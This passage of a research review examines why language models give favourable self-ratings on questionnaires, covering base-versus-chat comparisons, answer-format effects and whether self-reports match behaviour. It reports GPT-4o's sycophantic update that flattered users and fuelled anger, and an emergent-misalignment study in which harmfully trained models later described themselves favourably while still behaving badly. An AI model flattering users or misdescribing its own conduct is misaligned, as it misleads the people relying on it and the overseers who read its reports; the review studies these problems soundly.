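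Base models are hard to test, however, because they continue a text instead of answering as a respondent would. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' adjusted answers to American census questions were much closer to an even spread over the options than to the answers of any real population. Models tuned to follow instructions departed further from an even spread but were generally no closer to the census. An even spread over a Likert scale averages to the midpoint, so a base model with a neutral average may have no lean, or it may not be responding to the question at all.

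### The same models before and after training

Only a few studies give base and chat versions of a model the same rating items, and they mostly use small models with public weights. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs on a 40-item values questionnaire, answered from 1 to 6, and a 44-item personality questionnaire, answered from 1 to 5. The base models could not reliably write out a rating, so the researchers read the probabilities of the numbered options from both versions. They used identical prompts and averaged over both orders of the options. The table shows how much the chat version's ratings differed from the base version's on three socially approved qualities. Benevolence here means caring for people close to you, and universalism means concern for all people and for nature.

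| Model pair | Benevolence (1–6) | Universalism (1–6) | Agreeableness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 |
| Average | +1.08 | +0.98 | +0.56 |

On a nine-point scale, the averages correspond to increases of 1.7, 1.6 and 1.1 points. Positive text alone would not explain these large shifts, because both versions of each model learned from the same text before the later training began. One pair hardly differed on the two values, so later training does not always produce the shift.

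Song and colleagues' results suggest a more selective change than a general increase in agreement, which would have raised the ratings of all ten values on the questionnaire, including power. On average, the value that an item measures accounted for 42% of the variation in ratings in the base versions and 61% in the chat versions. The researchers then rewrote the items to describe conduct without naming the value. For example, an item about the importance of helping people became one about being the first person a stranded friend calls. With these items, the figure was 45% for both versions. The chat models apparently separated the values more sharply only when the wording made them obvious. The contrast between the two wordings went the same way in all four pairs of models, but four pairs are too few for it to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

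The change in ratings did not carry over to conversation. Song and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to replies that expressed the same three qualities in answer to real people's questions. The chat versions favoured such replies more than the base versions did in seven of the twelve comparisons and less in five.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 27 answers to each item. The chat versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less between runs on most traits. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly, although conscientiousness is a desirable trait.

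The size of these differences is uncertain. Han and colleagues' figure for openness (1.48) is a coefficient from a regression that predicts from a model's scores whether it is a base or chat version. Each additional standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds of being a chat version by exp(1.48), or about 4.4, with the other traits held constant. The coefficient doesn't measure the difference between the two groups' averages, although Han and colleagues describe the chat models as about 1.5 standard deviations higher. The regression could also hide a difference in conscientiousness, because it holds correlated traits constant.

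Together, the two studies are fair evidence that the later training moves self-ratings in a desirable direction, but weaker evidence that raters' preferences are responsible. The later training usually includes imitating example replies as well as maximising a reward, and a model could learn to describe itself as kind from the examples alone.

### What OptimismBench measures

Cho and Koshiyama tested a larger set of models, including recent commercial ones, on judgements about the future. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, both from 0 to 100. Their measure is

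skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A positive skew counts as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with skews between +4.2 and +16.6. The only pessimistic models were Anthropic's two larger ones, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the skew was zero.

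The labels do not fit the skew formula, which simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. A model that gives success 70% and failure 15% looks optimistic, but its skew is −15. A model that gives them 60% and 55% has a skew of +15, although it also rates failure as more likely than not. The formula has the same form as Sühr and colleagues' agree bias, with success and failure in place of the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. It measures how readily a model assigns a high probability to whichever outcome the question names, which is closer to acquiescence than to optimism.

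Two of the models show the difference. GPT-5.4-mini gave average probabilities of 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure, a skew of +13.1. Cho and Koshiyama note that it inflated both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 43.4% and 48.9%, a skew of −7.7. Averaging the direct estimate of success with the one implied by the failure question removes the effect of the tendency to agree, leaving 50.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47.3% for Sonnet. GPT-5.4-mini's estimate of success is still higher, but by only 3.5 points, whereas the skews differ by 20.8. Since the scenarios have no correct probabilities, neither average can be called biased.

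Read this way, the results still show differences between developers. Most models lean towards agreement, but the larger Claude models lean away from it, in line with Claude models' low agreement scores on the Lithuanian survey. The leans are small. On a nine-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini's would raise an average rating by about 0.5 and Sonnet's would lower it by 0.3. Cho and Koshiyama also left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals. These made up 2% to 30% of a model's answers, so the skew covers only the answers in which a model took a side.

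The same study includes eleven pairs of base and chat models, the largest such comparison here.

| Family | Pairs | Base skew | Chat skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 and 3 | 5 | −12.4 to +16.1 | −21.4 to +9.0 | −16.2 to −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 4 | −33.7 to +1.9 | +7.3 to +21.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

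Six of the base models have a positive skew and five a negative one, and their average is −1.5. Pretraining text evidently does not give models a shared habit of agreeing, though little can be inferred from this about whether it makes them favour positive words. Later training lowered agreement in every Qwen pair and raised it in every Llama pair. The Mistral result is weak evidence because only 11% of the base model's answers were usable. The share was about 60% for the two Llama 3.1 base models.

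Cho and Koshiyama hypothesise that Llama's training gave more weight to helpfulness and Qwen's to truthfulness. The claim that assistant training makes models agree is too simple, and older experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues are also evidence against it. According to Hasan and colleagues, those experiments showed that training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the wording changes that bias people.

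Training may push models towards desirable answers more consistently than towards agreement. In Song and colleagues' study, Qwen3-30B's ratings of benevolence and universalism rose by about a point each, while agreement fell in all four Qwen 3 pairs that Cho and Koshiyama tested. The comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks and models of different sizes, but it fits the view that training teaches models which answers sound good without always making them agree.

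A pilot with seven models and ten scenarios points to a further limit. Cho and Koshiyama asked the models how strongly they recommended a course of action and, separately, its alternative. Ratings that offset each other would total 100, but six of the models gave ratings that totalled between 31 and 87. These models tended not to endorse either option strongly, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of approval. When asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were, all seven gave ratings that totalled between 116 and 142. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimistic, but a plan can have both large opportunities and large risks.

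### Pleasing a user and rating a statement

The best-known case of training that made a model too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users in trials liked it and OpenAI released it.

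This episode supports the first part of the chain, because changing the reward changed the behaviour of a model that millions of people were using. It is much weaker evidence about rating scales. A sycophantic model follows the user, so its answers change with the user's opinion. It shares an angry user's anger, and if the user says that an essay is terrible, it should rate the essay low. Positivity bias, however, always shifts ratings towards the favourable end. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that a learned preference for agreement can favour opposite sides of the same issue, depending on which side the user takes. A questionnaire item such as "I am talkative" doesn't reveal the user's opinion, so sycophancy alone does not predict a high rating.

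Cho and Koshiyama reworded their scenarios to be about "you" or "your friend" instead of "a person". This changed the results by less than two points in the two models they tested, so a tendency to please the user probably did not cause the skew towards favourable ratings.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested whether models follow the rules that their developers publish. OpenAI asks its models for rational optimism, so some encouragement is deliberate, but in one example GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees to a user. When models judged whether replies followed the rules, however, GPT-4.1 was relatively harsh and Gemini 2.0 Flash relatively lenient. A model can apparently be too encouraging to a user and still judge replies strictly, though a single example of such encouragement is weak evidence.

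Models are selective even in praising users. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, told models about plans and decisions and recorded whether they responded with praise, criticism or neither. When a user mentioned campaigning for Joe Biden, GPT-4o began its reply with "That's great!", but when the candidate was Donald Trump, it called campaigning a significant decision. In the main experiments, the models often praised users, but whether they praised someone for following a news source depended more on the source's trustworthiness than on its politics. The models also largely agreed on which everyday actions deserved praise. Peterson presumes that training after pretraining is the main cause but leaves the question open. If this presumption is right, the training has taught models to praise what people generally approve of, which would produce social desirability bias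 on a rating scale more readily than acquiescence.

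## The format explanation: answer options and prompts shape the number

According to the format explanation, much of a model's rating comes from the labels on the answer options, their order and the wording of the instruction, rather than from any attitude towards the item. Researchers can test this by changing these features while keeping the item the same.

### How a model can prefer a digit

An answer prior can arise because a digit's probability depends on the whole prompt, not just on the statement being rated. For example, the instruction to reply with a number from 1 to 9 may by itself make a model lean towards 7.

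One way to estimate the prior is to keep the instruction and the scale but replace the statement with something empty, such as "N/A". Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, instead ask the model for a random number within the scale's range. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability in either case. The correction then divides the prior out:

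corrected p(y) = [p(y | item) / prior(y)^λ] / Σ [p(k | item) / prior(k)^λ],

where the sum runs over all the digits k. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 1 the division is complete, and at λ = 0 nothing changes. Asato and colleagues chose values between 0.1 and 1 by checking which worked best on a sample with human scores.

The table shows a complete correction with invented figures. Given the empty prompt, the model also assigns 4% to each of the digits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, which it never uses for this item.

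| Digit | Empty prompt | "I am talkative" | Second ÷ first | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 46% |
| 6 | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 31% |
| 7 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 15% |
| 8 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |

The correction changes the most probable digit from 7 to 5 and lowers the average from 6.3 to 5.8. The statement tripled the probability of a 5 but left the probability of a 7 unchanged, so the 7 is weak evidence about talkativeness.

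Models differ in their prior preferences for numbers, and not all favour high ones. Asato and colleagues measured these preferences in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all now old. Llama 3.1 and Prometheus, a model built for grading, preferred the highest scores. Gemma 2 preferred both ends of the scale, and Qwen 2.5 and Mistral tended to produce a 1. The preferences also changed with the range of the scale and the task described in the prompt. Such preferences could explain a positivity bias common to many models only if those models shared the same preference, and these five did not.

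Removing the prior helped unevenly. When the models scored how similar two sentences were, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but about four-fifths of that gain came from Llama, which had started near zero. When they scored the helpfulness of chatbot replies from 0 to 4, the correlation barely moved. Most of the models gave a 3 to most replies, although people gave a 4 most often. These models had shown little preference for 3 when picking random numbers, so the prior did not cause this clustering, and correcting for it made the 3s even more common.

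The correction also assumes that a fair rater would start by giving every answer option the same probability. If most replies are helpful, a rater can reasonably expect a high score before reading a reply, and dividing out that expectation removes useful information as well as bias.

### Labels, places and the direction of the scale

If the label "A" always comes first in a list, a preference for that label looks the same as a preference for the first position. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) separates the two by offering models four meaningless labels (ZK, MP, RV and QT) in changing orders, 50 times per model. One model kept choosing the same label wherever it appeared, while another kept choosing the same position regardless of the label.

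On a rating scale, researchers can reverse the numbering. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changed "5 = excellent" to "1 = excellent" for seven models that graded texts on five benchmarks. They converted the reversed scores back and counted how many matched the originals exactly. Models do not always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran the original version twice. Their measure is

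deficit = (agreement between two ordinary runs) − (agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run).

When grading summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its own score 90% of the time, but it gave an equivalent score only 65% of the time after the scale's numbering was reversed, a gap of 25 percentage points. For the newer GPT-5.4, the gap was 4 points. The gap exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The numbering affects the scores, but most scores still followed the meaning of the scale, since a model that ignored the meaning would have given equivalent scores only when it chose the midpoint.

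Comparing the average scores from the ordinary and reversed scales would show whether the usual numbering makes scores more favourable, which exact agreement does not show. Suppose an item deserves v on a nine-point scale and a preference for high digits adds b. The ordinary rating is v + b. On the reversed scale the model writes (10 − v) + b, which converts back to v − b. Half the difference between the two ratings is then b, and their average is v. This works only if the preference is equally strong in both directions, which Kim and colleagues do not assume. They found that averaging the two directions usually brought scores closer to human ratings than a single run did. But in 20 further comparisons it never clearly beat both alternatives, averaging two ordinary runs or two reversed ones, so much of the benefit may come from having two scores.

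The order of the options drastically changed some older models' answers. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose "strongly conservative" to describe itself in 99.6% of runs. When the options were reversed, it chose "strongly liberal" in 99.3%, so it almost always picked the last option in both cases. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a smaller effect in Phi-3-mini, a small model that answered survey questions as members of various groups. Reversing the options moved its average answers towards the later options by about a fifth of the scale, equivalent to 1.6 points on a nine-point scale.

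A preference for the last option looks like a positivity bias if "strongly agree" comes last. According to *Stance Drift* (2026), most surveys list the options from positive to negative, so the same preference would look like disagreement. In that study, reversing the order hardly changed a measure of the models' stances (0.570 in the usual order, 0.584 in the reversed one).

Questions with two defensible answers are useful for detecting order effects because neither answer is obviously the approved one. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, wrote such questions about policies on which developed countries differ, including nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The model chooses a point on a five-point scale between two opposing positions, so it cannot endorse both. Models rarely chose the neutral midpoint and were often incoherent, yet they agreed closely with one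 another when they did take a side. If the models all saw the two positions in the same order, a shared tendency to favour the first or the second could explain some of this agreement. Asking each question in both orders would test this.

Several other recent studies found mostly modest order effects:

- In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models choosing among five responses to an escalating crisis picked each place in the list between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% that we would expect without a preference. On arms-control questions with two options, however, Llama chose the second 65% of the time.
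- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which leaned towards the last option by 23 percentage points on yes/no questions and towards the first by 16 points when it restated its answer freely.
- *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers opinion questions on scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, with high numbers meaning agreement in one version and disagreement in the other. For the small models in this study, the direction generally made no significant difference. The number of points mattered more, mainly because two-point scales gave much worse results than the rest.

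The last of these studies gives no reason to expect a special effect at nine points, but a longer scale may still leave more of its options unused. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites an experiment that increased the number of scale points from 2 to 14 while keeping the items the same. Every model used the scale less fully as it grew.

### Rewording the prompt

The most systematic test of wording is by Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters a 44-item personality questionnaire and a second one on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, both with five answer options. Each model answered as five different personas. For each persona, the researchers wrote five versions of four features of the prompt:

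- the description of the persona
- the task instruction
- the item ("Is talkative" or "Has a lot to say", for example)
- the symbols for the options (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5).

This makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for every persona and item, all meant to ask the same thing.

Schwager and colleagues compared a model's answers under two prompts by measuring how far, on average, probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of answer probabilities into the other. If a model puts all its probability on 4 under one prompt and splits it evenly between 3 and 4 under another, the distance is 0.5. On the personality questionnaire, the average distance between two of the 625 prompts ranged from 0.50 points for the steadiest model to 1.05 for the least steady. On a nine-point scale that would be 1.0 to 2.1 points, as large as the gap between models' and reviewers' ratings of research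 papers. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did.

They also estimated how much of the variation in answers each feature explains, written R² below, and combined the results into an artefact share:

artefact share = (sum of R² for the four wording features) / (that sum + R² for the choice of persona).

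A share above 50% means that supposedly irrelevant wording explained more than who was answering. Many items were above 50%, including some in the 14-billion-parameter models. On the second questionnaire, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

These percentages sound worse than they are. The formula compares four features with one, so the share would be 80% even if all five explained equal amounts. The personas also give a model little information. One describes a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which doesn't show how narcissistic she is. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that such thin descriptions could make the artefacts look more dominant, and they did not test large commercial models or let any model reason before answering. The distances between prompts are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on how distinct the personas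 are.

The distances have no sign, however. They show that a small model's rating can move by a point when the prompt changes, but not whether the usual prompts push it upwards. A researcher who uses a single prompt could find a positivity or negativity bias by accident.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

Researchers can prompt a model for only a number or for reasoning followed by a number. Libovický (2026) compared these two approaches in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's attitudes. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered either by always taking the most probable next token or by sampling many replies. The table gives the typical gap between the models' answers and the American averages, converted from Libovický's squared differences to points on a nine-point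 scale.

| Model | Number only, most probable | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, most probable | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

By the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.8 points and Germany and Iran by 2.1. Depending only on the procedure, Mistral could therefore appear fairly close to Americans or further from them than any two countries in the comparison are from each other.

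Sampling reduced the gap in every case, presumably in part because averaging many replies avoids the extremes that a single whole number can reach. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. With sampling, it brought three models closer to people but moved EuroLLM further away, and without sampling, it made Mistral and Qwen much worse. Libovický recommends reasoning with at least 100 samples, but these results support sampling more than reasoning.

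Reasoning seems to weaken a model's preference for options in certain positions in the list. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" to multiple-choice test questions reduced that preference in almost all models. Unlike "I am talkative", though, test questions have right answers that reasoning can find. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes from earlier research that reasoning does not eliminate the bias and that researchers should vary the order of the options instead. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that a few random orders were enough to reduce the error for most of the grading models they tested.

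### The same judgement as a grade and as a yes or no

The number of answer options can change how favourable a judgement looks. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to answer as people from an American survey. The models judged 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and, in a separate task, whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative. The researchers counted a graded answer as favourable if it was above the middle of the scale, and they split answers exactly in the middle at random between favourable and unfavourable.

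| Task | Answer format | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value statements | Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| | Yes = support | 60.7% |
| | 1 = support, 0 = oppose | 65.7% |
| | 0 = support, 1 = oppose | 58.7% |
| Headlines | Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| | Neutral letters, K and L | 24.6% |
| | "Is this headline positive?" (yes) | 23.2% |
| | "Is this headline negative?" (no) | 59.3% |

The models supported the statements less often in all three binary versions, whichever label stood for support, so a preference for one label can't explain the drop. With the headlines, the neutral letters also lowered the share of positive judgements. In the last row, where "no" meant positive, the models chose "no" so often that the result reversed. This suggests they also leaned towards "no", though yes/no leans differ from model to model.

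Lu and colleagues cite a field study in Honduras that found the opposite pattern in people, with households 13% more likely to say yes in a binary format than on a graded scale.

Compared with human ratings of the headlines, the models' binary judgements were too negative, while their graded ratings showed no systematic bias. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a general positivity bias on graded scales, because the estimate covers only five models and is too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias in either direction. There were no human answers to the value statements, so the 74.5% could be too high, the 60.7% could be too low, or many of the graded answers could have been a lukewarm 6, which counts as support here but might become a "no" when the model has to choose.

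### What an answer prior cannot explain

With the same instruction and options, an answer prior is the same for every item. Suppose that the probability of digit y is proportional to content(y, item) × prior(y), where the content term is the effect of the statement. For two statements,

p(y | "I am generous") / p(y | "I am stingy") = constant × content(y, "generous") / content(y, "stingy").

The prior cancels when the two ratings are compared, because a model that answered only from the invented prior in the earlier table would average 6.3 on both statements. If a model gives "generous" an 8 and "stingy" a 3, it must be responding to the words.

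A preference for high digits looks like acquiescence unless researchers reverse the numbering. Some of the agree bias that Sühr and colleagues report may therefore be a preference for high numbers.

The prior need not move every item by the same amount. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that a preference for one position mattered most when the two options were nearly equal in value. By analogy, a preference for high digits would raise lukewarm ratings more than firm ones. Ratings of unflattering statements that the model clearly rejects would stay low, while ratings of statements it is unsure about would rise. The questionnaire as a whole would then look selectively favourable, even though the prior had not caused the rejections.

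Format also does little to explain why the chat models in Song and colleagues' comparison rated themselves as more benevolent than the base models did, since both answered identical prompts. Training might have given the chat models a stronger preference for high numbers, but that would not have raised only some of their ratings.

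## The sincere-report explanation: ratings describe how the model behaves

A high self-rating is biased only if it overstates how well the model behaves. Developers train chat models to be honest, helpful and kind. If the training works, a model that strongly agrees it is honest and kind is right. It is like the respondent in the spending example whose 8.5 for "I am generous" comes entirely from real generosity. The model's ratings may be higher than people's because it behaves better than people do, at least in the situations the questionnaire asks about.

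If ratings describe how the model behaves, models that rate themselves as cautious should act more cautiously than models that don't, and training a model to behave badly should lower its ratings of itself. Neither test can show whether ratings are too high on average, because raising every rating by the same amount wouldn't change the models' ranking or the drop after harmful training.

The explanation also requires a fact about the model for the rating to describe. *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024), an early critique of this research, gives the example of ChatGPT mildly disagreeing that it regularly makes new friends. ChatGPT makes no friends, so only full disagreement describes it accurately. Statements about caution, honesty or the length of replies are fairer tests because observers can check them.

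### Self-ratings before and after harmful training

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models' self-ratings change when training changes their behaviour. The experiment relies on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers took three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then realigned each copy by training it on correct answers or secure code.

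To measure behaviour, the researchers gave each version 320 provocative prompts, had GPT-4.1 score the replies for harmfulness, and counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. For the self-ratings, they used six pairs of opposites, such as harmless and harmful, in four formats:

- choosing one of the two words
- giving a number from 0 to 10
- rating a Likert item such as "My behavior is aligned rather than misaligned" from 1 to 5
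- answering an unrelated question in French or German, after reading that harmless agents use one language and harmful agents the other.

They collected 500 answers per pair in each format. They also reversed the Likert statements and swapped the order of the words and the roles of the languages, so that a fixed preference for one answer would cancel out. None of the prompts showed the model examples of its own behaviour.

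Averaged over all pairs and formats, self-rated misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. These scores correspond to self-approval ratings of roughly 8.7, 4.8 and 7.5 on a nine-point scale. The table compares measured harmfulness with the self-ratings for the harmless/harmful pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training data and model size | Measured harmfulness: original → misaligned → realigned | Self-rated harmfulness: original → misaligned → realigned |
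|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Code, full | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Code, mini | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Code, nano | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

Across the 15 versions, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. Self-ratings worsened in all six cases of harmful training. A model with a fixed flattering self-description would not show this change. Realignment gave less consistent results. The nano trivia model lost only a fifth of the harmfulness it had gained, but its self-rated harmfulness fell by four-fifths of the earlier rise, so it was again describing itself favourably while still behaving badly.

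Random answering could also explain the rise in self-rated misalignment. Because of the counterbalancing, a model that answers at random scores about 0.5. The misaligned code models averaged 0.38 over the six pairs, and Vaugrante and colleagues note that these models often produced random or irrelevant output. A model that answered at random three-quarters of the time and otherwise answered like the original would also score about 0.38.

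The trivia models averaged 0.67, which is too high for random answers. But they had learned to give wrong answers, and a model that treats "good" as the right answer to "good or evil?" might say "evil" for that reason alone. Training on correct answers would then reverse the self-rating too. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may also teach models to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection. They also cite earlier work in which models trained to make risky decisions could later describe that tendency. A habit of giving wrong answers would not explain that result. Self-ratings probably carry some information about large changes in a model's behaviour.

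### Twenty-five models and 151 raters

Ordinary models differ from one another much less than a model differs from its misaligned copy. Contreras tested whether self-ratings track these smaller differences. Questionnaires for people ask about parties and friends, so a model's ratings could fail to match its behaviour because the items don't suit models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things chatbots do: 240 five-point Likert items and 60 scenarios with four possible responses. One of the Likert items is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Twenty-five models from early 2026 answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

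The answers to 100 of the Likert items formed five groups, or factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (keeping to instructions and withholding judgement), boldness (originality and strong opinions), verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue) and guardedness.

To sample behaviour, Contreras had each model reply five times to 20 everyday requests, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors, and three models rated all 2,500. The table shows how strongly the models' self-ratings correlated with people's ratings. Reliability is an estimate of how closely a second, similar set of human ratings would match the first.

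| Factor | Correlation (95% interval) | Reliability of people's ratings | Correlation corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The average correlation was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Only verbosity showed a sizeable correlation, and even self-ratings of verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

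The self-ratings themselves were extremely reliable. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with scores from the last 15, and items within a factor agreed closely. This consistency did not make them valid, meaning that they did not measure what they were supposed to measure. Averaging 30 answers removes random variation but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Suppose a model's average self-rating is

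self-rating = b + e + n,

where b is its actual behaviour, e is a stable error in how it describes itself, and n is whatever random variation remains. If the three are unrelated and their variances across models are 1, 9 and 0.1 (invented figures), then

reliability = (1 + 9) / (1 + 9 + 0.1) = 0.99,

correlation with behaviour = 1 / √(1 + 9 + 0.1) = 0.31.

Contreras suggests that training produces this kind of stable error because it teaches models to present themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match that presentation.

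### Could noise explain the weak correlations?

A defender of sincere reporting can reply that the human ratings are noisy too. People agreed only modestly about individual replies, and each model's score rests on a median of 37 ratings. Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero, but one can estimate how much and correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of people's ratings).

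For guardedness, the corrected correlation is −0.14 / √(0.975 × 0.62) = −0.18. The correction cannot turn a negative correlation into a positive one, and it leaves four of the five factors near zero. People's ratings also correlated at 0.51 on average with the model judges' ratings, which would not happen if the people's ratings were mostly noise.

The small number of models is a more serious limitation. For guardedness, the top of the interval is 0.16, or about 0.21 after the same correction, so a strong link is unlikely. The study found no link for responsiveness and boldness, but the top of the interval corresponds to about 0.67, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

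The choice of requests also matters. Only four of the 20 were meant to bring out guardedness, and on those four the correlation was 0.35 instead of −0.14. Models that call themselves cautious may be more cautious when a request calls for it. But on the four requests aimed at responsiveness, the correlation was −0.42. Contreras warns that both figures rest on too few ratings to trust.

These correlations are also weak evidence about whether models rate themselves too highly overall. All 25 models rated themselves low on deference, with averages from 1.01 to 1.98 out of 5. If none of them is deferential, those ratings are accurate, and we would expect a weak correlation because the models are so alike. That explanation doesn't work for guardedness, where people saw consistent differences between models. The five factors also don't include honesty or kindness, the qualities on which a sincere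 high rating is most plausible.

Using models as judges would have made the self-ratings look more accurate. On responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Similar standards for how a good assistant sounds may be built into different models, so a developer who checks self-ratings only against model judges could mistake agreement for accuracy.

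### Specific questions and separate conversations

Han and colleagues found that models' stable scores on broad personality traits did not consistently predict what the models did in five tasks. This is a demanding test, because even in people the correlation between traits and particular actions rarely exceeds 0.20, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Intentions about a specific action correlate with that action at about 0.47. The researchers therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, and then gave the models the task.

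The researchers ran each model 54 times with different temperatures, system prompts and versions of the questions. The correlations show whether runs with higher self-ratings also had more of the matching behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
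| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When models gave ratings and did the tasks in the same conversation, the link between ratings and behaviour across the first three tasks combined was as strong as it is in people, but answers to Big Five questions predicted almost nothing about behaviour. When the ratings and tasks were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a positive link overall.

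For sycophancy, the models' answers to the questions were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Having its own answers in the prompt evidently changed what a model did next, so the answers worked more like an instruction than a report. The honesty result is the most favourable to the sincere-report explanation. For stereotypes, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased answers, so the self-rating predicts behaviour, but a reader who took it at face value would draw the wrong conclusion.

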